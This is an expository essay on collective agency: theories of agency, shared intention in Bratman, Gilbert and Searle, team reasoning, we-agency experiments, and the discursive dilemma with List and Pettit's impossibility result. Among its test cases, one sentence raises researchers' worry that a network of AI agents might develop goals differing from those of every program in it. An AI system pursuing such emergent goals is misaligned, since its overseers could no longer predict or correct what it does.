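# Can a group be an agent? How the answer depends on what an agent is

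## What is being asked when we ask whether a group can be an agent?

A collective agent, which many philosophers call a "group agent", is a group that is itself an agent, over and above its members. The usual candidates are organised bodies such as firms, courts, universities, churches and states, and some writers add colonies of ants, bees and termites. People say that a company wants higher profits, that a court takes a view of a statute, or that one country distrusts another, as if these groups had minds of their own. Economists and political scientists model firms and states as rational decision-makers, with the same tools they use for individual people. Philosophers disagree about whether these ways of speaking and modelling describe an agent that exists in addition to the members.

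The current debate dates from the 1980s and 1990s, when Margaret Gilbert, John Searle, Michael Bratman, Raimo Tuomela and others tried to say what distinguishes people who act together from people who merely act side by side. Philosophers have since disagreed widely about collective agents, and much of their disagreement is about what "agent" means rather than facts about firms or ants. Two observers may agree about everything that happens in a boardroom and still disagree about whether the board is an agent, because one requires only beliefs and goals and the other requires a living body. Stapleton and Froese (2015) conclude in *Is Collective Agency a Coherent Idea?* that the answer depends on the theory of agency one adopts.

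### What an agent is

In the most general terms, an agent is a being with the capacity to act. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* starts from this definition, but it settles little without an account of what acting is. Stapleton and Froese find two requirements in the definition, that there is an individual and that this individual can act. Both requirements are difficult to apply to groups.

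A person has a skin and a nervous system, but an observer can draw a line around almost any set of people and give the set a name. In *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, Christian List mentions the pedestrians on a street at a given moment. They form a collection, but nobody explains anything by treating the collection as an agent. Stapleton and Froese point out a similar problem in robotics. Engineers call a robot or a program an agent if it has a function and behaves so as to fulfil it, but an outside observer decides where the system begins and ends and whether its movements count as success.

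By agency, philosophers usually mean the capacity for intentional action, not the much broader sense in which acid acts on metal and the moon acts on the tides. On an account that goes back to Elizabeth Anscombe and Donald Davidson, an event is an action if the agent intended it under at least one description. Someone who turns on a light and thereby alerts a burglar has done both things, although she meant to do only the first. Likewise, a firm that cuts its prices and thereby ruins a rival has done both, provided that a firm can intend anything.

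List offers a definition that says what this proviso would require. An intentional agent is an entity, within some environment, that meets three conditions:

- It has states that represent how things are. These are its beliefs.
- It has states that set how it would like things to be. These are its desires or goals.
- It has a capacity to act on its environment on the basis of both, in pursuit of its goals and in line with its beliefs.

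In his example, a man goes to the kitchen to get tea because he believes there is some there and wants to drink it. The belief and the desire explain the trip and show why it was reasonable. Both are needed, since a man who wants tea but believes there is none has no reason to go, and neither does a man who knows there is tea but doesn't want any.

Philosophers use "attitude" as the general word for a belief, judgment, preference, goal or intention. To be an agent, a group must have attitudes of its own and act on them. Its members' attitudes are not enough, because then every crowd would count as an agent.

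The three conditions don't require an agent to be made of any particular material. List holds that animals, robots and organised collectives can all meet them, and he treats emotions, hopes and the capacity for moral reasoning as things humans have beyond what the conditions require. This fits well with functionalism, the view that a mental state is the state it is because of what it does, not what it is made of.

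The definition is nevertheless disputed, and some critics find it too demanding. Pacherie (2026), in *Agency*, observes that philosophers who begin with human intentional action find it hard to give a positive account of more elementary forms of agency. A bacterium that swims towards sugar seems to be doing something, but it is doubtful that it represents anything. Pettit (2023), who wrote a standard book on the subject with List in 2011, defines an agent more loosely as a system that acts to bring about certain goals, fixed or flexible. Other critics find the three conditions too easy to meet. The motivating example in List and Pettit's book is a robot, and *A Constitutive Account Of Group Agency* (2016) contains the objection that a robot has beliefs and desires only metaphorically. If so, a group could match the robot in every respect and still not be an agent.

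### Acting together, interacting, and being one agent

Three notions are easy to confuse here, partly because the same group can be an instance of all of them.

A joint action is something that several agents do together, whether or not the group is an agent. *Approaching Collectivity Collectively* (2021), a survey of research on collective action, describes two unrelated hikers who happen to follow the same trail at the same speed, one right behind the other. To a passer-by they look like a hiking party of two. Only a real party would be hiking together, and many philosophers attribute the difference to a shared intention, which is whatever makes several people's intentions an intention to act together. This description does not yet introduce the group as an agent in addition to the two hikers.

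A multi-agent system is a set of interacting agents, and calling it that doesn't imply that the whole is an agent. The term comes from computer science, where it typically refers to independent programs that each have a goal or function and communicate to coordinate their work. List remarks that research on such systems deals more with how the agents interact than with whether the system as a whole becomes an agent. Computer scientists also use "agent" for almost any program with a function, so they can call a whole system a collective agent without meaning what a philosopher would mean by the term.

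A collective agent, finally, is neither a deed nor an arrangement. It is something that acts.

Joint action does not guarantee a collective agent. When workers strike, or villagers cooperate to provide a public good, List says that the individuals remain the agents, even if they share intentions and all gain from the result. On some views, a collective agent does not require joint action either. Most scholars expect a group agent to have a group intention, according to the encyclopedia entry *Group Agency*, but List and Pettit allow that a group agent can form without a joint intention in certain circumstances. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Shared Agency* illustrates the difference between joint action and group agency with an example. Suppose that the United States is an agent and funds physics to win the space race. A graduate student supported by that money contributes by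 researching rockets and teaching engineers, but cares only about his career and his mortgage. He is part of the larger agent without being committed to its aim, whereas people who paint a house together are each committed to painting it.

*Approaching Collectivity Collectively* does not accept that people can act jointly without their group being an agent. It holds that a collective action is the action of a collective, and that a football team in play is a system that organises itself and regulates what its players do. The definition of joint action allows for this view, but under it, the fact that people act together does not by itself show that their group is an agent.

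Stapleton and Froese distinguish a multi-agent agent, whose parts are themselves agents, from a multi-system agent, whose parts are not. Only the first is a collective agent in their sense. A human body is usually seen as a multi-system agent, because the person is an agent but the liver and kidneys are not. Human groups easily meet the requirement that the parts be agents, since nobody doubts that their members are. Artificial systems may fail it, because if the programs in a network are not agents, then even a network that became an agent would be a single agent with many components rather than a collective one.

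### Three questions under one heading

"Is collective agency a coherent idea?" can mean at least three things, and arguments for one answer often do service, improperly, for another.

One question is whether the idea of a group agent is coherent, like that of a parliament with a million members, or contradictory, like that of a married bachelor. Some definitions of "agent" would make it contradictory. If "agent" meant a single organism in a single body, a group of separate organisms could not be an agent, and no study of firms or colonies could change that.

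Another question is whether any collective agents exist. They can exist only if the idea of one is free of contradiction, but that is not enough. The idea of a million-member parliament, for example, is coherent, but no such parliament exists. Stapleton and Froese give an example closer to the topic. On their enactive theory, an agent is a system that produces and maintains itself and acts from needs that arise in doing so. They saw no reason in principle why engineers could not set up a network of programs from which such an agent emerges, but they wrote in 2015 that nobody had achieved this in practice.

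Another question is whether calling a group an agent is more than a figure of speech. "Microsoft intends to increase profits" might be shorthand for a statement about managers, board members or shareholders, and "The Roman Catholic Church is committed to certain values" for one about the clergy and other Catholics. List rejects this reading for organised groups because, he argues, social scientists cannot explain what firms and states do without treating them as agents. Whether that argument succeeds depends on whether statements about the members could explain those actions equally well.

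Describing a group as an agent can be useful without the group literally being one. *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond, 2026) notes that people who say "country A wants X" usually mean it as an approximation, and that such approximations still help them predict events. Similarly, a map of an underground railway is useful even if it shows curved tunnels as straight lines. Someone could also give different answers for different groups, holding that an ant colony is literally an agent but that talk of what Microsoft intends is shorthand.

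We first have to ask whether the idea of a group agent contains a contradiction, because if it does, no group can be an agent. If it doesn't, we still have to look for actual examples. The way people ordinarily talk about companies and countries is evidence of group agents only to the extent that the talk is literal.

Writers on this topic also use "coherent" to describe a group's attitudes, as distinct from the idea of a collective agent. Majority votes on connected questions can commit a committee to contradictory judgments even though every member is consistent, a result known as the discursive dilemma. "Inconsistent" is the better word for such a committee. But if an agent needs reasonably consistent attitudes, and no group could reliably have them, then the coherence of the idea of a collective agent would be in doubt too.

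### The theories and the test cases

Six conceptions of agency give the main answers. On the belief-and-goal conception, an agent is anything that meets List's three conditions. On the predictability conception, a thing is an agent if observers can predict its behaviour well by treating it as having beliefs and goals and acting rationally on them. Daniel Dennett named this strategy the intentional stance, and Jørgensen and colleagues apply it to groups. The inner-organisation conception also requires the thing to contain states that really represent the world and really produce its behaviour. On the enactive conception, an agent must be a system that keeps itself in existence and acts from its own needs. *A Constitutive Account Of Group Agency* represents a fifth conception, on which an agent must be able to commit itself to norms and answer for its conduct. This requires normative competence,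 which is the ability to recognise reasons, judge by them and act on the judgment. The sixth conception requires phenomenal consciousness, which means that there must be something it is like to be the agent.

These views need not all conflict. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a position on which the standard theory of intentional action covers one central kind of agency and leaves room for simpler kinds. A group might then be an agent of one kind and not of another, and some of the disagreement would be about which kind a given purpose requires. For instance, it seems to take more for an organisation to deserve blame than for its next move to be predictable.

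Five cases, chosen because they differ in how long the group lasts, how it reaches decisions and what its members are, provide a common test:

- Two people walking together. In Gilbert's example Jack and Sue are out on a walk, and if Jack goes so fast that Sue cannot keep up, she has standing to rebuke him.
- A three-member committee that votes. It settles connected questions by majority, and its decisions stand whatever each member privately thinks of them.
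- An ant colony. Its workers are so specialised that they cannot survive alone, and it moves to a new nest by way of each ant's own walk there.
- A corporation. It has written procedures and a legal identity of its own, and it can outlast everyone who founded it.
- A network of AI agents. The programs in it plan, act and exchange messages, and researchers such as Jørgensen and colleagues worry that a network of this sort might come to have goals that differ from those of every program in it.

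## When people act together, is there an agent besides them?

Two people walking together are the simplest of the five test cases. They have no votes, offices or written rules, so if acting together is enough to create another agent, it should create one here.

Bratman (2008), in *Modest Sociality and the Distinctiveness of Intention*, adds a third person to Gilbert's example. Two friends walk down Fifth Avenue while a stranger happens to walk alongside them. All three keep roughly the same pace and avoid bumping into each other, but only the friends are walking together. Searle makes the same point with a crowd, in an example the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts. People scattered around a park all run to a shelter when it starts to rain. On another occasion, dancers make exactly the same movements there as part of a performance, and only they are doing something together.

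Most philosophers say that the friends share an intention, because simpler explanations of the difference fail. Coordination doesn't explain it, because the friends coordinate with the stranger too. A common goal doesn't explain it either, because people can have the same goal without acting together. Butterfill (2016), in *Planning for Collective Agency*, imagines two strangers who each set out to paint a large bridge red, start at opposite ends and learn of each other only when they meet in the middle. Mutual knowledge is also not enough, since the friends and the stranger may all know what the others are doing and each do what suits him best given that knowledge. Philosophers who appeal to shared intention disagree about what it is, and about who or what has it.

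### Intentions in individual heads

Raimo Tuomela and Kaarlo Miller proposed in 1988 that ordinary individual attitudes are enough for the intention that joint action requires. On their account, a group member has this intention if she intends to do her part, believes that the conditions for success are met, and believes that the members mutually believe they are met.

Searle replied with the example of a business school's graduating class who have all studied Adam Smith's theory of the invisible hand, on which people serve the general good by pursuing their own. Each graduate intends to do his part in helping humanity by pursuing his selfish interests, and each may believe that this will work and that his classmates believe so too. They meet Tuomela and Miller's conditions, but they go their separate ways and do nothing together. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes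 to Shared Agency*, Natalie Gold and Robert Sugden make the related objection that Tuomela and Miller's account would count every Nash equilibrium as a shared activity. A Nash equilibrium is a combination of choices in which nobody could do better by changing only his own, so the account would include even two prisoners who each betray the other.

Tuomela and Miller could exclude the graduates by requiring each person to intend his part as part of a shared activity, but then they would be using the notion they set out to explain. Searle concludes that the collective element is basic. Each dancer has a "we-intention", "we are performing this piece", and her intention to run to the shelter derives from it. A we-intention is a special kind of attitude, but it is still the attitude of one individual. Searle rejects the idea that a group mind forms whenever people cooperate.

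Searle allows that someone could have a we-intention alone. A man who pushes a stalled car may think "we are pushing the car" when the person beside him is only stretching before a run, or when he is hallucinating and nobody is there. A we-intention is therefore not enough to show that people are acting together, let alone that they form an agent. Searle also leaves open how several people's intentions must fit together. Two friends can each have a we-intention without sharing one, as when one thinks "we will go to the beach this afternoon" and the other thinks "we will work in the library".

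Tuomela's later theory, unlike the one he wrote with Miller, centres on intending in the "we-mode", that is, as a member of the group and for a group reason that all participants share. The business graduates have no such reason, since each acts on his own interest. But this requirement seems too strict for some joint action. Legislators from rival parties can pass a law together although each side finds the other's reasons unacceptable. And when members do share a group reason, it guides what happens because each of them adopts it, so the we-mode doesn't by itself require a subject besides the members to have the intention.

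### Bratman's interlocking plans

Bratman thinks that ordinary intentions will do, provided they have the right content and the right connections. On his view an intention is part of a plan. Someone who intends to go to New York is under rational pressure to settle how she will get there and to rule out options that would keep her at home. Two friends share an intention to walk together, and act on it, if seven conditions hold:

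- Each intends that they walk.
- Each intends that they do so partly by way of the other's intention that they walk.
- Each intends that their subplans, such as the route and the pace, be compatible.
- Each is disposed to help the other if help is needed and not too burdensome.
- Each keeps her intention only as long as the other keeps hers.
- Each responds to what the other intends and does, in ways that keep the walk going.
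- All of this is common knowledge between them.

These conditions use "walk" in a neutral sense, in which the friends are also walking with the stranger. Otherwise the account would be circular. Bratman offers the conditions as sufficient, and allows that other arrangements might also amount to a shared intention.

He uses a few cases to show why each intention must refer to the other person's. Two mafiosi might each intend that they go for a walk, and plan to bring it about by forcing the other to come. Neither intends the other to walk by his own choice, so they fail the second condition. A woman might intend to go to New York with a friend, partly by way of his intention to go, but she fails the third condition if she plans to trick him on to the train when he means to drive. The stranger on Fifth Avenue expects the friends to keep walking and takes account of it, but he doesn't intend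 that they do, and may even be looking for a way to delay them.

David Velleman raises a difficulty for the first condition. To intend something is to settle it, so it seems that a person can intend only what she thinks is hers to settle. If one friend settles whether they both walk, the other has nothing left to decide. Bratman answers that a person can intend something that depends partly on factors outside her control if she can reasonably predict them. For example, she can intend to sunbathe this afternoon when she expects sun. Similarly, each friend can predict that the other will intend the walk if she herself does. Neither controls the outcome alone, but each can expect her own intention to lead to the walk by leading the other to intend it too.

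This account includes only individuals, their attitudes and the relations between them. Bratman allows that the two friends may form a "group causal agent", because the structure of their plans as a whole affects the world, but he denies that the pair is normally the subject of the shared intention. A subject that intends one thing must have many other attitudes that cohere with it, and two people on a walk share too few. This argument depends on how little people share in small, temporary activities, so a group with many stable common commitments might still be the subject of an intention.

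### Gilbert's joint commitment

Gilbert starts by observing that when Jack and Sue are walking together, Sue may rebuke Jack for walking too fast. A passer-by has no standing to do so, and Gilbert infers that Jack owes it to Sue to walk at a pace she can match. Sue can also object if Jack turns down a side street without a word, because he is not in a position to end their walk by himself. A personal intention is different, since whoever forms it can drop it at will. Gilbert therefore argues that no set of personal intentions can amount to a shared intention, however well they fit together.

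Gilbert instead explains shared intention by a joint commitment. People form one when each openly expresses readiness to be committed together with the others, and unless they have agreed otherwise, they can cancel it only together. She calls people who have such a commitment a "plural subject". She holds that a shared intention can survive even when none of them personally intends to carry it out. Suppose two hikers have agreed to climb to the top of a hill, and each has privately decided to stop halfway but hasn't yet told the other. If somebody asks how far they intend to go, Gilbert thinks "to the top" is still a true answer.

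Bratman agrees that people who act together usually have obligations to each other, but he thinks these are ordinary moral obligations that arise from promises, assurances and reliance. Two admirers of Ayn Rand can sing together after each has said "no obligations". Two men who raid a village act together, but if one plunders lazily, the other has no right to complain. Gilbert replies that the obligations of joint commitment are of a special, non-moral kind, and that they hold even between raiders and even when one party has coerced the other into taking part. This protects her theory from the counterexamples but makes it harder to say what such an obligation is, beyond the standing to rebuke that it was meant to explain. Critics also find the ban on leaving unilaterally too strong. Others suspect that her account is circular, since expressing readiness to one another already looks like something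 people do together.

Does the plural subject count as an agent besides Jack and Sue? Bratman reads Gilbert as saying that it literally has the shared intention. Gilbert has explained, however, that "plural subject" is only a label for people who are jointly committed, and that it implies the existence of nothing beyond their joint commitment.

Butterfill (2025), in *Three strategies for shared intention*, distinguishes plural subjects from aggregate subjects. Several people are a plural subject if one and the same mental state belongs to each of them, much as siblings share a parent. An aggregate subject is a further thing whose parts are themselves subjects. His example is the Portuguese man o'war, an animal composed of polyps that are born as animals in their own right. It can survive a change in the polyps that make it up, whereas a plural subject is just certain individuals and does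 not survive the loss of one. Jack and Sue could therefore be the plural subject of an intention without there being a third agent. Only an aggregate subject would be a collective agent in the sense of something over and above its members.

### What sentences about "they" and "the court" require

Everyday language seems to favour an extra agent. "They carried the sofa" has one subject and one verb, and it can be true although neither person carried the sofa alone. Kirk Ludwig denies that the grammar needs a group to do the carrying. On his analysis, which builds on Davidson's idea that sentences about actions are about events, the sentence has two readings, and they differ only in the order of "each" and "an event":

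- Separately: for each of them, there was an event of carrying the sofa of which that person was an agent.
- Together: there was an event of carrying the sofa, and each of them was an agent of it.

On both readings, the sentence mentions only individual agents. The reading with one event does not imply cooperation. In another of Butterfill's examples, commuters pile into a lift and their combined weight makes it stick. They broke it together, in a single event to which each contributed, although each may have tried to keep the others out. Ludwig's analysis explains the form of the sentence, but an account of shared intention is needed to explain how the commuters differ from a team of saboteurs.

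Sentences about intentions are harder to interpret. "The twins intended to win the race" usually means that each twin intended to win, but if they are running a three-legged race, it can seem to mean that they shared one intention. Butterfill accepts that the language may not require us to recognise a joint subject of that intention, as Ludwig argues, but he adds that Ludwig's argument doesn't rule one out. Anyone who wants to add such a subject therefore needs a reason other than grammar.

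"The court ruled" is harder to analyse this way. Suppose nine judges decide a case by five votes to four. If "the court" is short for "the judges", the sentence means that there was one event, the ruling, to which each judge contributed. This reading can include the four dissenters, since they took part in the vote even though they opposed its result. It works less well when a court overrules a decision it made eighty years earlier. No judge sat on both occasions, so no single group of judges made both decisions, yet we say that the same court did. One could read "the court" as "whoever held the office of judge at the time", but then we also have to explain offices and the rules by which votes become a ruling. Brian Epstein has stressed that such conditions can lie outside the group, as when a body can act only after an official who isn't a member has convened it.

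Ludwig limits his conclusion to sentences with plural subjects and treats institutions separately. Even so, the problem with "the court" does not prove that a court is an agent. Butterfill describes protesters who form a barrier across an entrance. The barrier remains when one protester replaces another, so it is not identical to the people who formed it, but nobody supposes that it has intentions. Likewise, "the court" might name something that outlasts its judges but does not think.

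The choice of examples affects how plausible all this looks. Stoutland (2008) sees an individualist bias in the literature's frequent use of painting a house or moving a piano, which people do together but could conceivably do alone. By contrast, no judge could deliver a nine-member court's ruling alone. An account that fits moving a piano may therefore succeed partly because one person could conceivably do it.

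### Hi-Lo and the question "what should we do?"

Another argument for a collective standpoint comes from a very simple game. Jack and Sue each choose High or Low without communicating, and both know the payoffs, which the table gives with Jack's first:

| | Sue chooses High | Sue chooses Low |
|---|---|---|
| Jack chooses High | 2, 2 | 0, 0 |
| Jack chooses Low | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

It seems obvious that both should choose High, but it is surprisingly hard to explain why using standard game theory. In the standard theory, each player looks for the best reply to what the other will do. If Jack expects Sue to choose High, he gets 2 from High and 0 from Low. If he expects her to choose Low, he gets 1 from Low and 0 from High. Both matching pairs are therefore Nash equilibria, so Jack needs to predict Sue's choice before he can make his own, and Sue needs to predict his.

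Let *p* be the probability Jack gives to Sue's choosing High. High is then worth 2*p* to him and Low is worth 1 − *p*, so High is better if *p* is more than 1/3. He would choose High if he thought her equally likely to do either, but best-reply reasoning gives him no reason to think that. He can consistently believe that she is perfectly rational and will choose Low because she expects Low from him, just as he can believe that she will choose High because she expects High from him.

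Michael Bacharach, and later Gold and Sugden, proposed that people solve such problems by team reasoning. Jack asks "what is best for us?" rather than "what is best for me, given what she will do?" He compares the four combinations, finds that High and High is best, and does his part in it. Sue does the same. Neither has to predict the other's choice to see which combination to aim for. But Jack still needs some confidence that Sue reasons this way too. If he thought she would choose Low with a probability above 2/3, choosing High would give them both a lower expected payoff than choosing Low.

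Gold and Sugden count the intentions that people reach in this way as shared intentions. Butterfill sets out how one could argue that the team thereby becomes an agent. Decision theory lets us attribute preferences to anything whose choices fit a certain pattern, whatever it is made of. Suppose that several people regard themselves as parts of one agent, all ascribe the same preferences to it, rank the combinations of their actions by those preferences, and each do their part in the highest-ranking combination. Their combined behaviour will fit the pattern, and if that is all there is to having preferences, the team has them.

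The team could even have what Sugden calls autonomy, meaning that it could act on an objective contrary to every member's preference. For example, a group of friends might act on an objective that ranks pubs above wine bars even though each friend prefers wine bars. In Hi-Lo, however, the team's preferences match both Jack's and Sue's. The team has only one preference ranking, for one decision, so Bratman's point that a subject needs many connected attitudes counts against treating it as an agent. Jack and Sue also do all the reasoning. The standpoint each of them adopts is enough to explain why they choose High, and adding the team as a third reasoner explains nothing more. The case for an agent would be stronger if a group kept its own ranking through many decisions and that ranking differed from those of its members.

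Butterfill doesn't think philosophers must choose one theory. Two people facing a pile of dirty dishes could set out to meet Bratman's conditions, or regard themselves as the joint subject of one intention, or ascribe preferences to an aggregate agent and do their parts in satisfying them. He argues that if they live by one of these theories, we have reason to accept that it could be true of them, unless something such as incoherence or ignorance counts against it. But people can also live by the belief that a guardian spirit directs them, and to explain their conduct we then have to cite the belief, not the spirit. Butterfill can reply that an aggregate agent, unlike a spirit, might consist in the pattern of attitudes and choices that these people produce. This reply succeeds only if such a pattern is sufficient for agency.

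### One plan in each head

Butterfill's 2016 chapter applies a similar change of question to planning. It begins with a possible counterexample to Bratman. Ayesha and Beatrice are each handcuffed by one wrist to the steering wheel of a moving car, and neither can steer it alone. Each wants to drive it over a cliff with both of them inside and plans to force the other at gunpoint, but loses her gun. Each then notices that the other intends the same thing and decides to rely on that intention instead. They now intend that they drive over the cliff by way of each other's intentions and compatible subplans, and all this is common knowledge. Bratman's main conditions seem to hold. Yet each treats the other's intention as a replacement for the gun, whereas Thelma and Louise, in the film, decide together to drive off a cliff. Butterfill concedes that the example is not decisive, because a defender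 of Bratman can insist that Ayesha and Beatrice do act together.

Butterfill thinks the missing element may be a different kind of planning. Suppose two people have to carry a table through a narrow doorway. In interconnected planning, the kind Bratman describes, each plans her own movements and adjusts them to what she knows of the other's plan. In parallel planning, each asks how two people in their position should move the table, and makes a single plan that covers both people's movements. Butterfill suggests that people act together if each intends that they do the thing, they pursue that intention by parallel planning, and their plans match in a predictable, non-accidental way. Ayesha fails this test, because someone who plans both people's actions as parts of one plan would no more think of forcing her partner than of forcing herself at gunpoint to do what she already intends to do.

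An obvious objection is that nobody can rationally plan actions that she knows another person will perform. Butterfill's answer draws on research into motor representations, which guide bodily movements such as reaching and grasping. These also occur in people who are watching somebody else reach, so a person can represent another's action in this way without confusing it with her own. Some behavioural and neurophysiological studies suggest that people who act together sometimes represent the whole action, not only each person's part. In 2016 he called the evidence recent and the conclusion a conjecture. His answer also fits moving a table together or playing a duet better than it fits planning to meet next month.

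If he is right, joint action involves closer unity than Bratman supposed, but no extra agent. Two people with matching plans for the whole task have two plans with the same content, one in each head. *Approaching Collectivity Collectively* plays down intentions further. When the main pack of riders in the Tour de France splits around a roundabout and rejoins, a shared intention to avoid crashes does not determine how the riders do this. The front rider reacts to the road and the others follow. The paper regards the pack as a collective that responds to its surroundings, but its description of the manoeuvre mentions only riders who respond to the road and to one another.

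### The experience of acting as "we"

Musicians, dancers and soldiers on parade sometimes report that they no longer feel like separate people. Psychologists have used the term "we-agency" for a state in which a person's sense of controlling her own actions gives way to a sense that the group is acting. *Sense of agency in joint action* (2024) reviews the experiments on this idea. These experiments used three main kinds of measurement.

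One measure is intentional binding. People judge a voluntary action and its effect to be closer together in time than an involuntary movement and its effect. In a study by Obhi and Hall, pairs of participants pressed a space bar together and heard a tone after a delay. Their estimates of the interval were the same whether they thought they had pressed before or after their partner, which suggests that binding extends to a partner's action. But binding also occurs in people who only watch someone else act. Another measure is sensory attenuation, the tendency for the effects of one's own actions, such as a tone, to seem weaker. The results for joint action are mixed. Researchers also ask participants how much control they felt. The answers tend to vary with each person's role and physical effort, and move towards "shared" control when the partner is predictable or the pair succeeds.

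None of this shows that the sense of individual agency disappears, as the we-agency hypothesis requires. Reddish and colleagues tested this more directly in 2020 by having people make the same movements in synchrony, which ought to blur the boundary between them. Participants felt that they influenced each other, but their ratings of their own agency did not fall. In other experiments, researchers replaced the human partner with a computer or robot, and binding disappeared for both the participant's contribution and the partner's. The review concludes that people who act together keep a sense of their own agency and have a connected sense of their partner's, and that psychologists should drop "we-agency" unless better evidence appears. It also notes that its alternative rests mostly on intentional binding, and that few laboratory tasks create a truly equal joint action, because one partner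 always starts and the other follows.

Even a clear finding of we-agency would not have shown that a collective agent exists. The experiments measure timing judgments, perceptions and ratings in individual participants. If two dancers each felt that a single "we" was moving, that would not give the pair an experience or an intention of its own. The feeling could also be mistaken, as Searle's hallucinating man is mistaken when he thinks "we are pushing the car".

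The feeling may be weakest in the groups that are the best candidates for agency. *Group Agents and the Phenomenology of Joint Action* contrasts "we did it", said by people who cook or dance together, with "the university did it", and finds a separate group entity only in the second case. It describes Kira, a composite of several real people, who helps to run a state university's diversity office and believes in its goals, but spends her days on email, meetings and reports that seem to have little to do with them. She doesn't experience the university's decisions as her own actions. The paper explains this by saying that large organisations have goals their members can't easily see into or revise, whereas people who dance or cook together can change what they are doing as they go.

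## Can a group keep one consistent set of beliefs and preferences?

Bratman argued that two people on a walk share too few attitudes for the pair to be the subject of an intention. Courts, parties and firms produce many rulings, programmes and resolutions, so they don't have this problem if these count as attitudes. But an agent's attitudes also have to fit together. Someone who believes both that the last train has left and that it hasn't can't use those beliefs to decide whether to run for it. Nobody is perfectly consistent, but most theories require an agent to be mostly consistent, or at least to correct contradictions when it finds them.

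If a group bases its attitudes on those of its members, it needs an aggregation rule to combine its members' attitudes into one set. Majority voting is the most familiar such rule, but it can lead to the discursive dilemma.

### Three judges and one contradiction

List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, take their main example from the legal scholars Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager. Three judges have to decide whether a defendant is liable for breach of contract. Under the law she is liable if and only if a valid contract put her under a duty and her conduct was a breach of that kind of duty. The judges, who all accept this law, hold the following views:

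| | Duty? | Breach? | Liable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | yes | yes | yes |
| Judge 2 | yes | no | no |
| Judge 3 | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

Every judge is consistent, including Judge 3, who thinks that the contract was invalid but that the defendant's conduct would have broken a valid one. Yet a majority finds that there was a duty, a majority finds that there was a breach, and a majority finds that the defendant is not liable. This happens because a different pair of judges supports each premise, and only Judge 1 accepts both.

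The dilemma can arise in court or anywhere else people reason together, but only when the questions they answer are connected. *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (List and Pettit 2004) cites Kenneth May's 1952 proof that, for a choice between two alternatives, majority voting is the only procedure that meets a set of attractive conditions, including equal weight for every vote. A court that had to answer only one of the three questions could therefore vote on it without risking the dilemma.

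### Why no even-handed rule avoids it

One might hope that a different rule, such as a two-thirds majority, would solve the problem. List and Pettit prove that no rule can meet all of the following conditions if the group has at least two members and must judge two independent propositions, their conjunction ("both are true") and the denial of that conjunction:

- Universal domain: the rule gives a result for every possible combination of members' judgments, as long as each member's own judgments are complete, consistent and closed under logic.
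- Anonymity: the result stays the same if the members swap their sets of judgments, so it doesn't matter who holds which view.
- Systematicity: the group's judgment on a proposition depends only on which members accept that proposition, and it depends on this in the same way for every proposition.
- Rational output: the group's judgments are complete (for each proposition, it accepts either the proposition or its denial), consistent (it never accepts both) and closed under logic (it accepts whatever follows from what it accepts).

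To see why these conditions clash, suppose a rule satisfies all of them. Systematicity requires the group's verdict on a proposition to depend only on which members support it, not on its subject. Anonymity requires that it not matter who those members are, which leaves only their number. So if two propositions have equally many supporters, the group must accept both or neither.

Universal domain requires the rule to produce a result for the three judges too. Two judges accept "there was a duty", two accept "there was a breach", and two accept "it is not the case that there was both a duty and a breach". The court must therefore accept all three propositions or none of them.

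If the court accepts all three propositions, it accepts that there was a duty, that there was a breach, and that there were not both. Closure then requires it to accept that there were both, so its judgments are inconsistent. If it accepts none of the three, completeness requires it to accept the denial of the third, which is that there were both a duty and a breach. That implies there was a duty, which the court has not accepted, so its judgments are not closed under logic.

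Larger groups face the same problem. If the group has an odd number of members, we can add the extra members to the three judges in pairs, with one member of each pair accepting both premises and the other rejecting both. Each pair adds one supporter to each of the three propositions, so their support stays equal. If the number is even, the problem arises when half the members accept the conjunction and half deny it. The rule must then treat the conjunction and its denial alike, but a complete and consistent group must accept exactly one of them.

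The argument doesn't assume majority rule, so it also applies to rules that require two-thirds support or that side with the minority. List and Pettit describe systematicity as the more controversial of the conditions, since it prevents a group from treating some questions as premises and others as conclusions. Dropping it doesn't remove every obstacle, because later theorems establish related impossibilities for many sets of questions using other conditions in its place.

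### Ways out, and what they cost

A group that always stays consistent must break at least one of the conditions. List and Pettit think organised groups routinely do this, and they examine several ways to do it.

The court could vote only on the premises and derive the conclusion. It would then find a duty and a breach, and hold the defendant liable. This premise-driven procedure breaks systematicity, because the judges' views on liability no longer count, and it can override even a unanimous opinion. List and Pettit imagine three workers who own a company together and must decide whether to give up a pay rise to pay for a safety device. They agree to do so only if the danger is serious, the device is effective and the loss of pay is bearable. Each worker thinks that exactly one condition fails, and each rejects a different one. Every premise therefore passes by two votes to one, and the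 company gives up the pay rise even though all three workers oppose doing so.

Deriving the conclusion from votes on the premises also rewards strategic voting. Suppose Judge 2 cares mainly about the outcome and thinks the defendant should go free. If he votes honestly that there was a duty, the court will hold her liable. If he votes against his own view that there was a duty, that premise loses two to one and she goes free. He would have no reason to misstate his view if the court voted on liability alone, but the court would then have no agreed grounds for its decision.

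The members may also disagree about which questions are the premises. One person may judge the parts first and infer the whole, while another may be more confident about the whole and reason back to the parts. Logic doesn't determine which order the group should follow.

A group can instead give priority to whatever it decided first. List and Pettit describe a political party that votes in January to cut taxes and in June to spend more on defence, and in September has to decide whether to cut other spending. If it has also ruled out borrowing, its earlier decisions settle the matter, even if most members now oppose cuts. This keeps its programme consistent, but the content of the programme depends on the order in which the questions came up. The same is true of the three judges:

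| Order of votes | First vote | Second vote | What the third question must be |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duty, breach, liability | duty | breach | liable |
| Duty, liability, breach | duty | not liable | no breach |
| Breach, liability, duty | breach | not liable | no duty |

The members' views are the same in every row, so whoever sets the agenda can choose which majority will lose. Members who foresee this may misstate their views on an early question to control a later one. Over longer periods, the votes of people who have since left may also bind the group.

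Another option is to let the members see the contradiction and repair it. The court could take a provisional vote, notice that the results conflict and ask the judges which judgment to give up. List and Pettit point out that the court could reject one of the premises instead of the conclusion. This procedure lets the judges reason about the whole set of judgments, which a mechanical rule doesn't allow. But at least some of them must accept a position they think is false so that the court can have a consistent one, and they may not agree on which judgment to give up. Each of the three possible repairs matches the view that one of the judges held from the start. Dropping "not liable" gives Judge 1's view, dropping "breach" gives Judge 2's, and dropping "duty" gives Judge 3's.

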